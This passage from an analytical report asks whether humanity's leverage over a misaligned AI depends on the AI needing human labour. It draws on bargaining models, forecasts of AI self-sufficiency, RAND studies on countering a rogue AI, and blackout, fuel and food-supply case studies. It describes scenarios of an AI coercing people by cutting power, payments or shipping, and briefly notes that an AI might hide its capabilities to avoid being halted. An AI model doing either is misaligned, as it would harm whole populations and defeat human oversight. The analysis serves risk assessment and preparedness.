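Mohseni proves these results from the model, but most of what makes them alarming comes from its assumptions. Four of these are that a more capable AI is more independent, loses less from a conflict, bargains harder and can do humans more harm. They are plausible, but new kinds of work that only humans can do might keep θ down. The claim that the AI would eventually need nearly perfect alignment for people to stay as well off as before also requires the AI's goals to be insatiable. The model treats a failure of bargaining as a single lasting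 state, in which stocks don't run down and engineers don't develop substitutes, so it is more useful for thinking about a stand-off over decades than about whether a city would survive its first month without power.

One of the proofs shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, they undercut each other, and each ends up with only its disagreement payoff. Dependence on humans therefore protects only a person or coalition that controls a chokepoint, meaning a supply the AI can't get elsewhere. In Mohseni's computed example, a small group that controls the AI's inputs stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs a highly aligned AI much earlier to stay better off. Jan Kulveit and co-authors, whom Mohseni cites, made the related argument in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human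 interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and that automation will end that reliance.

Fearon's commitment problem also applies to deciding when to halt AI development. In the model, humans who can still halt development do so when they expect worse terms later, even if a binding promise would leave both sides better off. But an AI that expects to be halted for being too capable has a reason to hide its capability, whether or not it is aligned. People could then miss the point at which halting would have benefited them.

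### How long AI will need people

θ is clearly well below 1 today, and the important disagreement is about how fast it will rise. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could become self-sufficient, which includes mining its own raw materials and making its own chips. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening, with a median forecast of 50 years.

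Much of the dispute is about robots. Cotra understood that manufacturers were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She conceded that they weren't very useful yet, but suspected the main limit was their software, which is improving fast. Lee thought the hardware was far behind too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and human bodies can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee had also seen a company's sidewalk delivery robots, little more than boxes on wheels, work well six years earlier, and they still hadn't spread everywhere.

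Lee's remarks about particular machines will go out of date sooner than the point about repairs and scale. Lee expects that, even with a good prototype, it will take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap and reliable robots. Cotra agrees that the number of robots matters, but argues that AI may not need that many and that far more intelligent systems might find another route, such as tiny self-replicating machines that are partly biological. To decide whether to change their views, Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve and how much of the AI supply chain machines take over, and Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easy they are to repair.

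Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects AI to get better at working things out by trial and error. Her argument is stronger for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers upstream of them, for which she relies on general-purpose robots.

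The chokepoint claim may depend less on whether AI is fully self-sufficient than on how many people it still needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions are necessary to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees. An AI that cut off payments or power would have to spare all of them, along with their families, their grocers and the people who maintain their roads, which would mean supplying much of the world economy. If the number fell to a few thousand, the AI could feed and protect them while everyone else went without. Cotra points out that a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors might then be enough. Lee doubts that the number could fall that far before robots can do everything. An AI that needs minerals from a mine in Chile needs somebody there to do the 1% of the job that a machine can't, and there are similar jobs all over the world.

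Neither of them has counted these people. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, work out which steps still need humans and track the number of people needed over time. Without such a map, the forecasts depend mostly on judgements about how far past progress in software and past delays in robotics will carry over.

### What people could threaten in return

In Mohseni's model, once an AI no longer needs people, only γ can give them leverage. The best-known proposal for using this kind of threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. States would deter each other from racing to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to succeed. These threats are between governments, but a government that could disable a rival's data centres might also be able to disable some of those running a misaligned AI.

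*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises several objections to MAIM. It works only if the important actors already believe in it, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. Cyberattacks and sabotage might not stop the most worrying project, and attempts could escalate towards nuclear war, though an unrestrained race also raises that risk. A stable MAIM regime could even make misalignment more likely, because each state would want AI that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, and such systems might come to seek power. This last objection is speculative, but it matters here because MAIM might help produce the AI that people would later have to deter.

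Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played members of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. If officials wrongly blamed a foreign state for an AI's attack, their threats of retaliation could start a war with that state.

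*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also published by RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. It covers electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

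The harm to humans would be severe. Nuclear pulses could cripple electricity and communications over huge areas while leaving much shielded equipment intact, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of an attack and respond in kind. An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems. It would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove it without the internet. The AI tools would do less damage, but they might escape control, and the restrictions meant to prevent this might leave them too weak to win.

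Vermeer deliberately considers an extreme case, an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which puts it close to θ = 1. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter or bargain with the AI. Against an AI that still needed people, local measures could be cheaper and more effective, especially if governments had planned them together in advance, as Vermeer recommends.

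Vermeer also insists that a nuclear pulse would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its goals than to humanity's ability to survive. An AI might reasonably doubt a human threat to use one, since people would be cutting off their own power or communications to stop the AI from doing so. But it would have less reason for doubt once it had carried out its own threat. Schelling warns that a punishment can go on until the victim has nothing left to lose, and a country that had already spent weeks without electricity or phones would give up much less by destroying what remained of its networks.

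## Case studies of large blackouts and recovery

Most systems a modern city depends on stop working soon after the power fails, so blackouts provide some of the best measurements of buffers and workaround times. Engineers ended some of the outages below overnight, while another lasted most of a year. In Ukraine, an enemy keeps attacking the grid while crews repair it.

### How engineers restart a dead grid

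A large power station needs electricity to run its pumps, fans and control systems before it can start generating, and it normally draws that power from the grid. After a total collapse, engineers have to begin with "black-start" plants, which can start without the grid. These are usually hydroelectric dams, or gas turbines with batteries or a diesel generator.

A black-start plant first energises a short stretch of line. Operators then use that line to start another power station and connect a few neighbourhoods to use the output. They add customers in small blocks because generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. If they add too many at once, the generators slow down, protective equipment disconnects them, and the operators have to begin again. Operators usually build several of these working patches, called islands, at once and join them when their alternating currents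 are in step. If a neighbouring country still has power, they can also restore power inwards from the border.

Engineers in Spain and Portugal went through these steps on 28 April 2025, after the whole system went down within half a minute at 12:33. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which summarises the official investigation by the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors that made voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect one after another. The chronology ENTSO-E (2025) published soon after the blackout shows that engineers re-energised a line from France at 12:44 and the link with Morocco at 13:04, and that several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun black starts by about 13:30. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that Spain had eight separate islands by 15:30, although some first attempts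 had failed.

Restoring power was harder in Portugal because its only neighbour, Spain, was also blacked out. Portugal's two black-start plants started at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed, and recovery sped up when a line from Spain came back at 18:36. Engineers finished restoring the Portuguese transmission grid at 00:22 and the Spanish one at about 04:00.

*Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that during the recovery France sent up to 2 gigawatts (GW) and Morocco 0.9 GW, while Spain's gas plants raised their output from about 5 GW before the collapse to about 12 GW. The four nuclear reactors that had been running shut down safely and contributed nothing to the restart. By 23:00 Spain was meeting about half of its demand, and by 07:00 the next morning 99.95%, according to the national grid operator,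 Red Eléctrica (2025).

If an AI blacked out one country, its neighbours could help with the restart, but after a continent-wide blackout every country would be in the position Portugal was in on the afternoon of 28 April 2025, or worse. Portugal's plants started before any line from Spain was working, so a lack of outside help seems to add hours to a restart rather than weeks. That holds only if the equipment is intact and enough black-start plants work, and neither is guaranteed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) includes recommendations on black-start capability, testing and communication.

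### Five blackouts compared

| Blackout | People affected | Time to restoration | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 2003 | About 50 million | Hours to four days | About 90 above normal in New York City | Lines touched trees in Ohio, and a control-room alarm system failed |
| Texas, February 2021 | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to four days | 246 by the state's count, including other effects of the storm | Cold shut down gas wells and power plants |
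| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | 50 to 60 million | About 10 hours for many, 18 for nearly all | 8 confirmed; perhaps 167 above normal in Spain | Rising voltage disconnected generators |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, September 2017 | 3.3 million | About 11 months for the last customers | About 2,975 above normal in under six months, from all effects of the storm | Wind destroyed much of the network |
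| Cuba, repeated collapses, 2024 to 2026 | About 10 million | One day to several days each time | No reliable total | Worn-out plants and lack of fuel |

During the 2003 Northeast blackout, some cities, including Cleveland, lost their water supply because the pumps needed electricity. Filling stations couldn't pump fuel, overloaded mobile networks dropped calls, and hospitals switched to generators. Hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers were on the subway when it stopped, and many walked home.

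The Texan grid never collapsed completely. Its operator deliberately cut off millions of customers because demand was far above supply, and later said the system had been less than five minutes from total failure. Some of the cuts hit equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. Water plants lost power and pipes froze, so more than 10 million people had to boil their water, and some hospitals lost water or heating. Families slept in their cars or burned furniture, and some people died of carbon monoxide poisoning from improvised heating. The cold caused about two-thirds of the deaths the state counted.

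The Iberian blackout came on a mild spring day, and mobile networks lasted only until their backup batteries ran out. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signals from users' phones to estimate that the share of Portuguese mobile users without any service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours, and to more than a third that evening. One operator with large battery reserves never had more than about 16% of its customers without service, while another lost up to 90% of its customers for over a day, longer than the power cut itself. In Spain, the share of users with a consistently fast connection fell from over 90% to 40% by 3pm, according to TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*.

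*Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) collects reports from emergency medical services. Traffic lights failed, which caused accidents and slowed ambulances. Most filling stations closed, lifts trapped people, and in some areas nobody could reach the emergency number. Patients with ventilators or oxygen machines at home had to find a hospital with a generator, and at least one of them died. No regional ambulance service had a plan for a blackout. The services coped by halting non-urgent transport, plugging ambulances into hospitals' generators and working closely with police, firefighters and utilities. Some crews had older radios that didn't rely on mobile networks but hardly knew how to use them.

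Euronews (2025) described a similar pattern in Lisbon, where a clinic sent its patients home and hospitals kept only emergency departments and the most urgent treatment running. Water utilities in Spain reported interruptions and lost pressure, and Bluefield Research's *Spain’s Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) notes that their recovery depended on backup systems.

In Puerto Rico the storm knocked out about 95% of mobile phone sites, and much of the island lost running water. Hospitals ran on generators, and people queued for hours to buy fuel. Neighbours shared generators and cleared roads themselves, and US Army engineers installed emergency generators at hospitals and water plants. Many people died because their medical care was interrupted.

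Cuba's grid keeps collapsing because its underlying problems remain. Its plants were already failing when the United States cut off fuel to the island in January 2026. In July, engineers worked for more than 24 hours to reconnect the country after its second nationwide blackout in under a week, according to Jamaica Observer's *Cuba restores its electrical grid after blackout* (2026). The grid collapsed again two days later, its tenth total failure in about two years, according to Castillo's *Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles* (2026).

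Cuba's grid collapse of 18 September began when two high-voltage lines failed one after the other. *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026* (Morales, 2026) counts it as the eighth of the year, while *Cuba's power grid collapses again* (CBS News, 2026) counts at least six since January. Engineers first used small generators to supply essential services (Mendoza, 2026, *Power Restoration Efforts Progress After Cuba's Electrical System Collapse*). A resident told CBS that there was no water and not enough food. Cubans have protested against the blackouts since 2024, and the government has suppressed the protests. So a state can lose its entire grid several times a year and still govern, although its people suffer badly.

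### Counting deaths from a short blackout

Officials usually count only deaths with an obvious link to a blackout, such as those caused by a failed ventilator. Epidemiologists instead estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect for that time of year. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates about 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, compared with seven confirmed deaths. The estimate comes from a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 that accounts for temperature, holidays and COVID-19. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase. The study found no clear increase in Portugal.

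The excess was no longer clear over the whole week, perhaps because some of those who died were frail and would have died within days anyway. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used Spain's official monitoring system and estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, which was not statistically significant. Eleven of the other 161 three-day periods they examined, from six years, had a larger excess. A ten-hour blackout in good weather therefore probably killed some people, but too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

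Other blackouts have been deadlier. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that linked the 2003 blackout to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths and a 122% rise in accidental ones. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, total deaths rose by about 11% over three days, though the typhoon itself may have caused some of the increase.

### When equipment has to be replaced

The Spanish grid recovered overnight because almost nothing had broken. Generators and lines had disconnected automatically to prevent damage, and engineers only had to switch them back on in the right order. In Puerto Rico, the hurricane had brought down poles, towers and lines over much of a mountainous island, and the public electricity company was already bankrupt. Crews needed months to bring in materials and reach remote places. At the end of December 2017, more than three months after the storm, nearly half of the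 customers still had no power from the grid.

Large transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again for towns and factories, can take longer to replace than poles and lines. Manufacturers usually build the biggest ones to order. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the average wait at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. By the second quarter of 2025, the firm's survey put it at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect generators to the grid, according to Power Magazine. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits, takes less time, with an average wait of 44 weeks according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

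These figures are waiting times in an ordinary market, where power companies and data centre operators compete for the factories' output. In an emergency, a government could move one country's orders to the front of the queue, use spares or take transformers from less important sites. Other European countries have sent Ukraine used transformers, for example. These measures would not help much if dozens of countries lost their transformers at once, because there would be few spares and everyone would need the same factories. An AI that caused such damage would face the same shortage, since its data centres also need transformers.

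### Estimates for an outage of months

Official studies of longer outages are alarming, but they rely mostly on scenarios because few rich countries have experienced such outages. In 2011 the German parliament's technology advisory office published a study of a hypothetical outage lasting at least two weeks across several German states. The office concluded that after a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential goods and services throughout the area, or fulfil the state's duty to protect people's lives. In 2018 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the president, concluded that an outage of weeks or months over a large part of the country would overwhelm existing national plans and resources.

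Neither conclusion is about permanent disempowerment, since a state that fails this badly may still have ministers, soldiers and engineers when the power returns.

Advocates of protecting the grid often say that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans. The figure goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel in which 90% of the population is dead a year after such an attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission that Congress had set up to study the threat, replied that it was in the correct range. He said that the country had no experience of such a loss, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, roughly a tenth of the population.

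Graham relied on a rough comparison with an earlier way of life, not a model of a blackout. His reasoning leaves out foreign aid, partial repairs, diesel machinery and people's ability to move. It also assumes that the country would be limited to a rural economy, although survivors would have modern knowledge and many working machines. The 90% figure came from an answer to a question about a novel, so people who quote it as a finding of the commission give it too much authority.

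Puerto Rico is the closest thing to a real test, and its toll was far lower. The island's government commissioned and then adopted an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths, about 0.09% of the population. The same proportion of Americans would be roughly 300,000 people, compared with more than 300 million if 90% died. But Puerto Rico's figure probably understates the toll of a national blackout, because ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and generators from a mainland that still had power. If a whole continent lost power, that help would have to come from much further away, and harvests might suffer too. The toll of a year-long continental blackout could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, and nobody has good evidence for a narrower range.

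### Ukraine, where the attacker keeps striking

Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity system since 2022 and has occupied the country's largest nuclear plant since March of that year. In the spring of 2024 alone, Ukraine lost about 9 GW of generating capacity to Russian strikes, by its government's count. Peak demand the previous winter was about 18 GW. Ukraine's energy ministry has counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector since September, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026).

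The resulting shortage is severe. In late November, Ukraine's grid operator said that outages lasted up to 16 hours a day in some regions, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026). Earlier that month, Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country* that some places had no power all day.

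Crews keep repairing the damage, but they can fall behind when strikes continue. *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repairs there took four days while the strikes went on. It also reports that Russia had damaged ten of one company's facilities in the region in a week, and that almost 700,000 families across the country had no power. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) describes repeat strikes that damaged equipment before crews had finished repairing it.

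If one crew needs four days to repair a facility and an attacker damages ten facilities a week, the repairs take 40 crew-days, so six crews working every day can just about keep up. If the attacker damages 20 a week, the same six crews fall further behind every week. An attacker that holds a chokepoint can therefore keep the supply off without stopping repairs completely, as long as it keeps causing damage faster than people can repair it.

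Ukraine has kept society working mostly by rationing electricity. Operators cut off households on a schedule so that essential facilities can keep their supply, and people use power banks and generators during the outages. The country also joined its grid to the rest of continental Europe's in March 2022, and by the end of 2024 it could import about 2 GW. Daily life is still very hard. One elderly woman in Kyiv gets electricity for only a few hours a day, and her flat loses heat, gas and water along with it, her daughter told ABC. *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor* (Harasym, 2026) surveyed 170 Kyiv residents and found that power, water and heating often fail at different times, so a flat can have electricity but no running water. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, so they may not be typical.

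Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told ABC that the attacks were overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage, and that Russia aimed to cause cumulative economic damage and "urban destabilization". In Bales's terms, many Ukrainians have suffered partial and temporary incapacitation. But Russia has been unable to turn this into domination. After more than four years, Ukraine's government still runs the country, fights the war and attacks Russia's energy industry. Ukraine's president says its strikes have disabled more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity.

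In some ways, an AI might be better able than Russia to keep a country blacked out. Russia has controlled Ukraine's grid from the inside only briefly and in part. In December 2015, Russian hackers took over the control systems of several regional power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored power by hand within hours. Ukraine has also received electricity, equipment and money from countries that Russia can't black out. An AI that ran the grids of a whole continent might remove that help and could also disrupt the phones and control systems that engineers need for a restart. In other ways, the AI would be weaker. Without missiles or drones, it would find it much harder to destroy a transformer a second time, and engineers who disconnected their equipment from its software could try to run the grid by hand, as the Ukrainians did in 2015.

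In the other blackouts, nobody was trying to stop the repairs. They show fairly well how long buffers last, such as the batteries that keep a mobile network running, and they show how long repairs take when everyone wants them to succeed. Spain's 18 hours is therefore probably close to the minimum for a country of its size, and an AI that opposed the restart could make it take much longer. The delay would depend mainly on whether engineers could regain control of their equipment and whether the AI could destroy it.

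## Measurements and simulations of food, fuel and transport supply

The invented country in the earlier example had 10 days of food, and whether its people starved depended on when substitute deliveries arrived. Real stocks are mostly larger but unevenly spread, and much of the food is grain in silos, which households can't use until somebody has moved and milled it.

### What is in store

In recent years, US Census Bureau statistics have put the stock of American food and drink shops at about three-quarters of a month's sales, or 23 days. The popular saying that any society is nine meals from anarchy implies about three days of food, which is probably too low for shops. However, the 23-day figure is based on value and includes wine and soap, while milk, bread and vegetables sell out in days. It also applies only to normal shopping. If everyone buys a fortnight's food in one morning, the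 shelves empty although the food is still in the town, and those who came late or couldn't afford to stock up are left short.

Some governments ensure that their countries hold larger reserves. Swiss law requires companies to store three to four months' supply of staples such as grain and sugar. Saudi Arabia holds two to four months of wheat, rice, sugar and cooking oil, according to Agroberichten Buitenland's *Impact of the Middle East War on Food Systems in the GCC* (2026), but its fresh produce lasts no longer than two weeks. In March 2025 the European Commission advised households to keep 72 hours of essentials at home.

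The world's grain stocks are much larger. In November 2026 FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, forecast that cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 seasons would equal 32.4% of yearly use, or about 118 days. Stocks are lowest then, because each country's season ends just before its new harvest. The 118 days is also based on grain use of all kinds, and less than half of the world's grain goes directly to people. Most of the rest is used for animal feed or fuel.

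If people ate all the grain themselves, the stocks would last longer. The stocks are 32.4% of the 2,974 million tonnes used each year, or about 960 million tonnes, which is 116 kilograms for each of 8.3 billion people. At 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram and 2,100 kilocalories per person a day, that would feed everyone for about 188 days, with no harvest and nothing else to eat.

World grain stocks equal about 118 days of normal use, but nobody could share them equally. The US Department of Agriculture has for years estimated that China holds about half of the stocks, and China uses only about a fifth of the world's grain. That leaves everyone else with about 74 days. FAO (2026) expects stocks to rise by 1.8%, largely because Russia and Ukraine can't export all their wheat. That wheat counts towards the world total but does little for the countries waiting for it.

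For oil, the main source is the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose member countries must hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. The IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) puts the oil in storage worldwide at 8.2 billion barrels in February 2026. The world was using roughly 105 million barrels a day, so this was about 78 days' worth. Some of that oil could not be used, because pipelines and refineries need a minimum amount inside them to work.

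### Three short interruptions

In September 2000 a few thousand British farmers and lorry drivers, angry about fuel tax, blockaded refineries and fuel depots. Most filling stations ran dry within a week. Hospitals cancelled non-urgent operations, and some supermarkets rationed bread and milk. The government took emergency powers and reserved fuel for essential services, and the protesters went home after about a week.

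Drivers made the shortage worse by filling their tanks. Britain sold about 80 million litres of petrol a day at the time. If 20 million drivers each add 20 litres on the same day, they take 400 million litres, or five days' sales. A threat to fuel supplies can therefore empty the pumps before whoever controls the supply has withheld much fuel. The government refused to give way during the blockade, but in November it froze fuel duty and cut taxes on lorries, so a small group had forced a partial concession on one question of tax policy.

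The Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its operator shut it down on 7 May 2021 after criminals broke into the company's business computers and demanded a ransom, and the company paid about $4.4 million. The pipeline restarted on 12 May, but the shortage in Washington, DC peaked two days later, when nearly nine in ten filling stations there had no petrol, because drivers had been panic buying and fuel moves slowly through a long pipe. The federal government let lorry drivers work longer hours to deliver fuel by road, and supplies recovered over the following weeks.

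United Natural Foods (UNFI) distributes groceries to more than 30,000 shops in North America and is the main supplier of the Whole Foods chain. It found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and took its systems offline, which disrupted order processing and left some shops with bare shelves. Staff handled orders manually, shops bought from other distributors, and the company had its main ordering systems running again about three weeks later. It estimated the lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. UNFI normally sells about $1.8 billion of goods in three weeks, so it lost about a fifth of its sales and maintained the rest while its systems were disrupted.

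The attackers in these two cases wanted money and were not trying to deprive Americans of food or fuel. An AI that wanted to do that might also attack the substitutes. UNFI's customers could switch to other distributors because those firms' computers still worked. If the same AI had been running every distributor's computers and had shut them all down, those customers would have had no alternative.

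### The Strait of Hormuz since February 2026

A much larger interruption began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran threatened to fire on ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through the strait. The average for March, April and May was 2.7 million, according to the IEA, which calls this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. The strait had also carried about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas.

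The loss was therefore more than 17 million barrels a day, or about a sixth of what the world used. Stocks fell by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day, which covered only about a fifth of the loss. IEA members agreed within two weeks to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, the largest release ever. By May this was adding 2.5 million barrels a day to the market.

Other adjustments covered the rest. Before the war, producers had been pumping more oil than the world used, which gave importers some slack. Saudi Arabia sent more crude by pipeline to the Red Sea, raising its exports there from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates used its own pipeline, and from April its tankers also sailed along the Omani coast with their transponders off to make them harder to track. By early June it was exporting almost 85% of its pre-war volume. The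 United States exported record amounts. China cut its crude imports by 40%, relying partly on oil it had already stored. High prices reduced consumption worldwide, and demand in the second quarter was almost 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier.

Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire in mid-June, but it broke down and the strait effectively closed again in early July. Gulf exports by all routes fell from 20 million barrels a day to around 12 million within the month (IEA, *Oil Market Report*, August 2026). Exports had recovered by autumn without a settlement. Flows through the strait itself reached 11.8 million barrels a day in October (Waters, *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*). That month, oil supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began (Xinhua, *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4*, 2026).

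Iran is still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, counted seven attacks on tankers in one weekly report in November, and total traffic was still about 65% below its pre-war level. *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that only 6% of the normal number of ships cross with their transponders on. Most of the oil leaves on ships that conceal their positions. Although Iran has missiles, mines and a coastline overlooking the route, it has been unable to keep the strait shut for long against crews and governments determined to use it.

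World oil stocks had fallen by 462 million barrels by the end of October, less than 6% of what was in storage before the war, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the IEA's figures. But there is a serious shortage of refined fuel, which lorries, tractors and ships run on, because most of the stock is crude oil. By October the Gulf's crude exports were back to 82% of their pre-war level, while its exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were at about half. Schuler reports that European diesel still cost about 77% more than before the war, and that IEA members plan to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February, including 15 million of diesel. If a cut-off also stopped refineries, the world's 78 days of oil would not be a reliable measure of how long deliveries could continue.

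### Food in the Gulf and fertiliser elsewhere

The closure also cut off food shipments. Gulf countries import up to 90% of their food, and about 70% of the region's food came through the strait, according to Arab News' *GCC states ‘face reliance on Saudi Arabia for food imports’* (2026). If reserves and alternative supply routes had been as limited as the chokepoint claim requires, Gulf cities should have gone hungry within weeks.

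Early in the war, Gulf shoppers emptied some shelves, but life went back to normal once shops had restocked, according to Alhurra's *War Puts Gulf Food Supplies Under Pressure*. Karim Elgendy of the Carboun Institute, a think tank, told The National (2026) that shelves in Dubai and Riyadh looked normal because governments were drawing on several months' reserves of staples. The United Arab Emirates had also built grain silos outside the Strait of Hormuz. Shippers rerouted some food bound for Saudi Arabia through Red Sea ports, which added 10 to 14 days to the journey.

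Prothom Alo's *Strait of Hormuz blockade drives up Gulf food bills* reports that roads through neighbouring countries were too congested and expensive to replace shipping through the strait, and that fresh food was affected first. Arab News' *Clock ticking as Hormuz standoff threatens Gulf's food supply* reports that the Emirates' alternative ports can handle less than a third as many containers as its main port. It attributes much of the region's resilience to money, since Gulf governments can outbid almost anyone for food and subsidise its price. Qatar spent billions of dollars on securing supplies in 2017, after its neighbours closed their borders to it and shortages appeared in its supermarkets.

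Money helps only while sellers can deliver and banks can process payments. An AI that controlled both payments and shipping might remove the protection that wealth gave the Gulf states, leaving them only their stockpiles.

The closure has also affected farmers far from the war, though more slowly, by reducing production of nitrogen fertiliser, which is made mainly from natural gas. FAO found that fertiliser was least affordable, relative to crop prices, between April and June. World cereal production has barely fallen so far. In December, FAO forecast a 2026 harvest of about 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7% below the 2025 record. But high fertiliser and fuel costs are now discouraging planting for 2027, and South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize, partly because of the weather. Food reserves do little to solve this problem, because the shortage comes a harvest later.

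### Simulations of a world without industry

Every interruption above left most of the world's farms, factories and ships working. Moersdorf and co-authors (2024) simulated how a worldwide loss of electricity, and of the industry that depends on it, would affect harvests. Several of the researchers work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes.

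Researchers fitted a statistical model that relates yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat around the world to the local climate and to farm inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then reduced or removed the inputs that depend on industry in the model and calculated the new yields. In the first year, when farmers ration their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields fall by 15 to 37% depending on the crop. Once those stocks are gone, yields fall by 35 to 48%.

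The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. Europe, the Americas and parts of India, China and Indonesia have large losses, up to about 75% in the worst places. Most African countries lose much less because their farmers already use little fertiliser or machinery.

These losses would be terrible but would still leave a large amount of food. If the later figures applied to all cereals, a world harvest of 3,000 million tonnes would shrink to between 1,560 and 1,950 million. If people ate all of it and shared it equally, it would provide about 1,750 to 2,190 kilocalories per person per day from grain alone. The United States typically produces about 450 million tonnes of cereals a year, and even a 75% loss would leave about 3,000 kilocalories a day for each American. Lower yields alone do not easily account for William Graham's estimate that about nine in ten Americans could die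 in a year without electricity.

The food shortfall could be larger than the model estimates. The model calculates yield, the harvest per hectare, so it doesn't count fields that nobody could plant without tractors, grain that rots because nobody can dry it, or grain that trains can't carry from Iowa to New York. It also uses places that farm without these inputs today to estimate what would happen to industrial farms that lost them. Farmers in those places have suitable tools, animals and seed, and an Iowan farmer who suddenly lost diesel would have none of them. On the other hand, the model doesn't allow for much adaptation, such as planting more land or moving workers back to farms.

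Lost harvests would also reduce trade. Florian Jehn, another ALLFED researcher, and colleagues (2025) used a network model of trade in the same four crops, which provide about 60% of the calories people eat. After a global loss of infrastructure, most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their imports. After a nuclear war that dimmed the sun and reduced harvests by a similar amount, most lost at least half. The war reduced imports more because a colder climate hits the main exporters hardest, while lost infrastructure reduces yields fairly evenly. The model only includes the effect of lower yields on trade, so an AI that also stopped ports or payments would do more damage. So would export bans, which governments often impose when prices rise.

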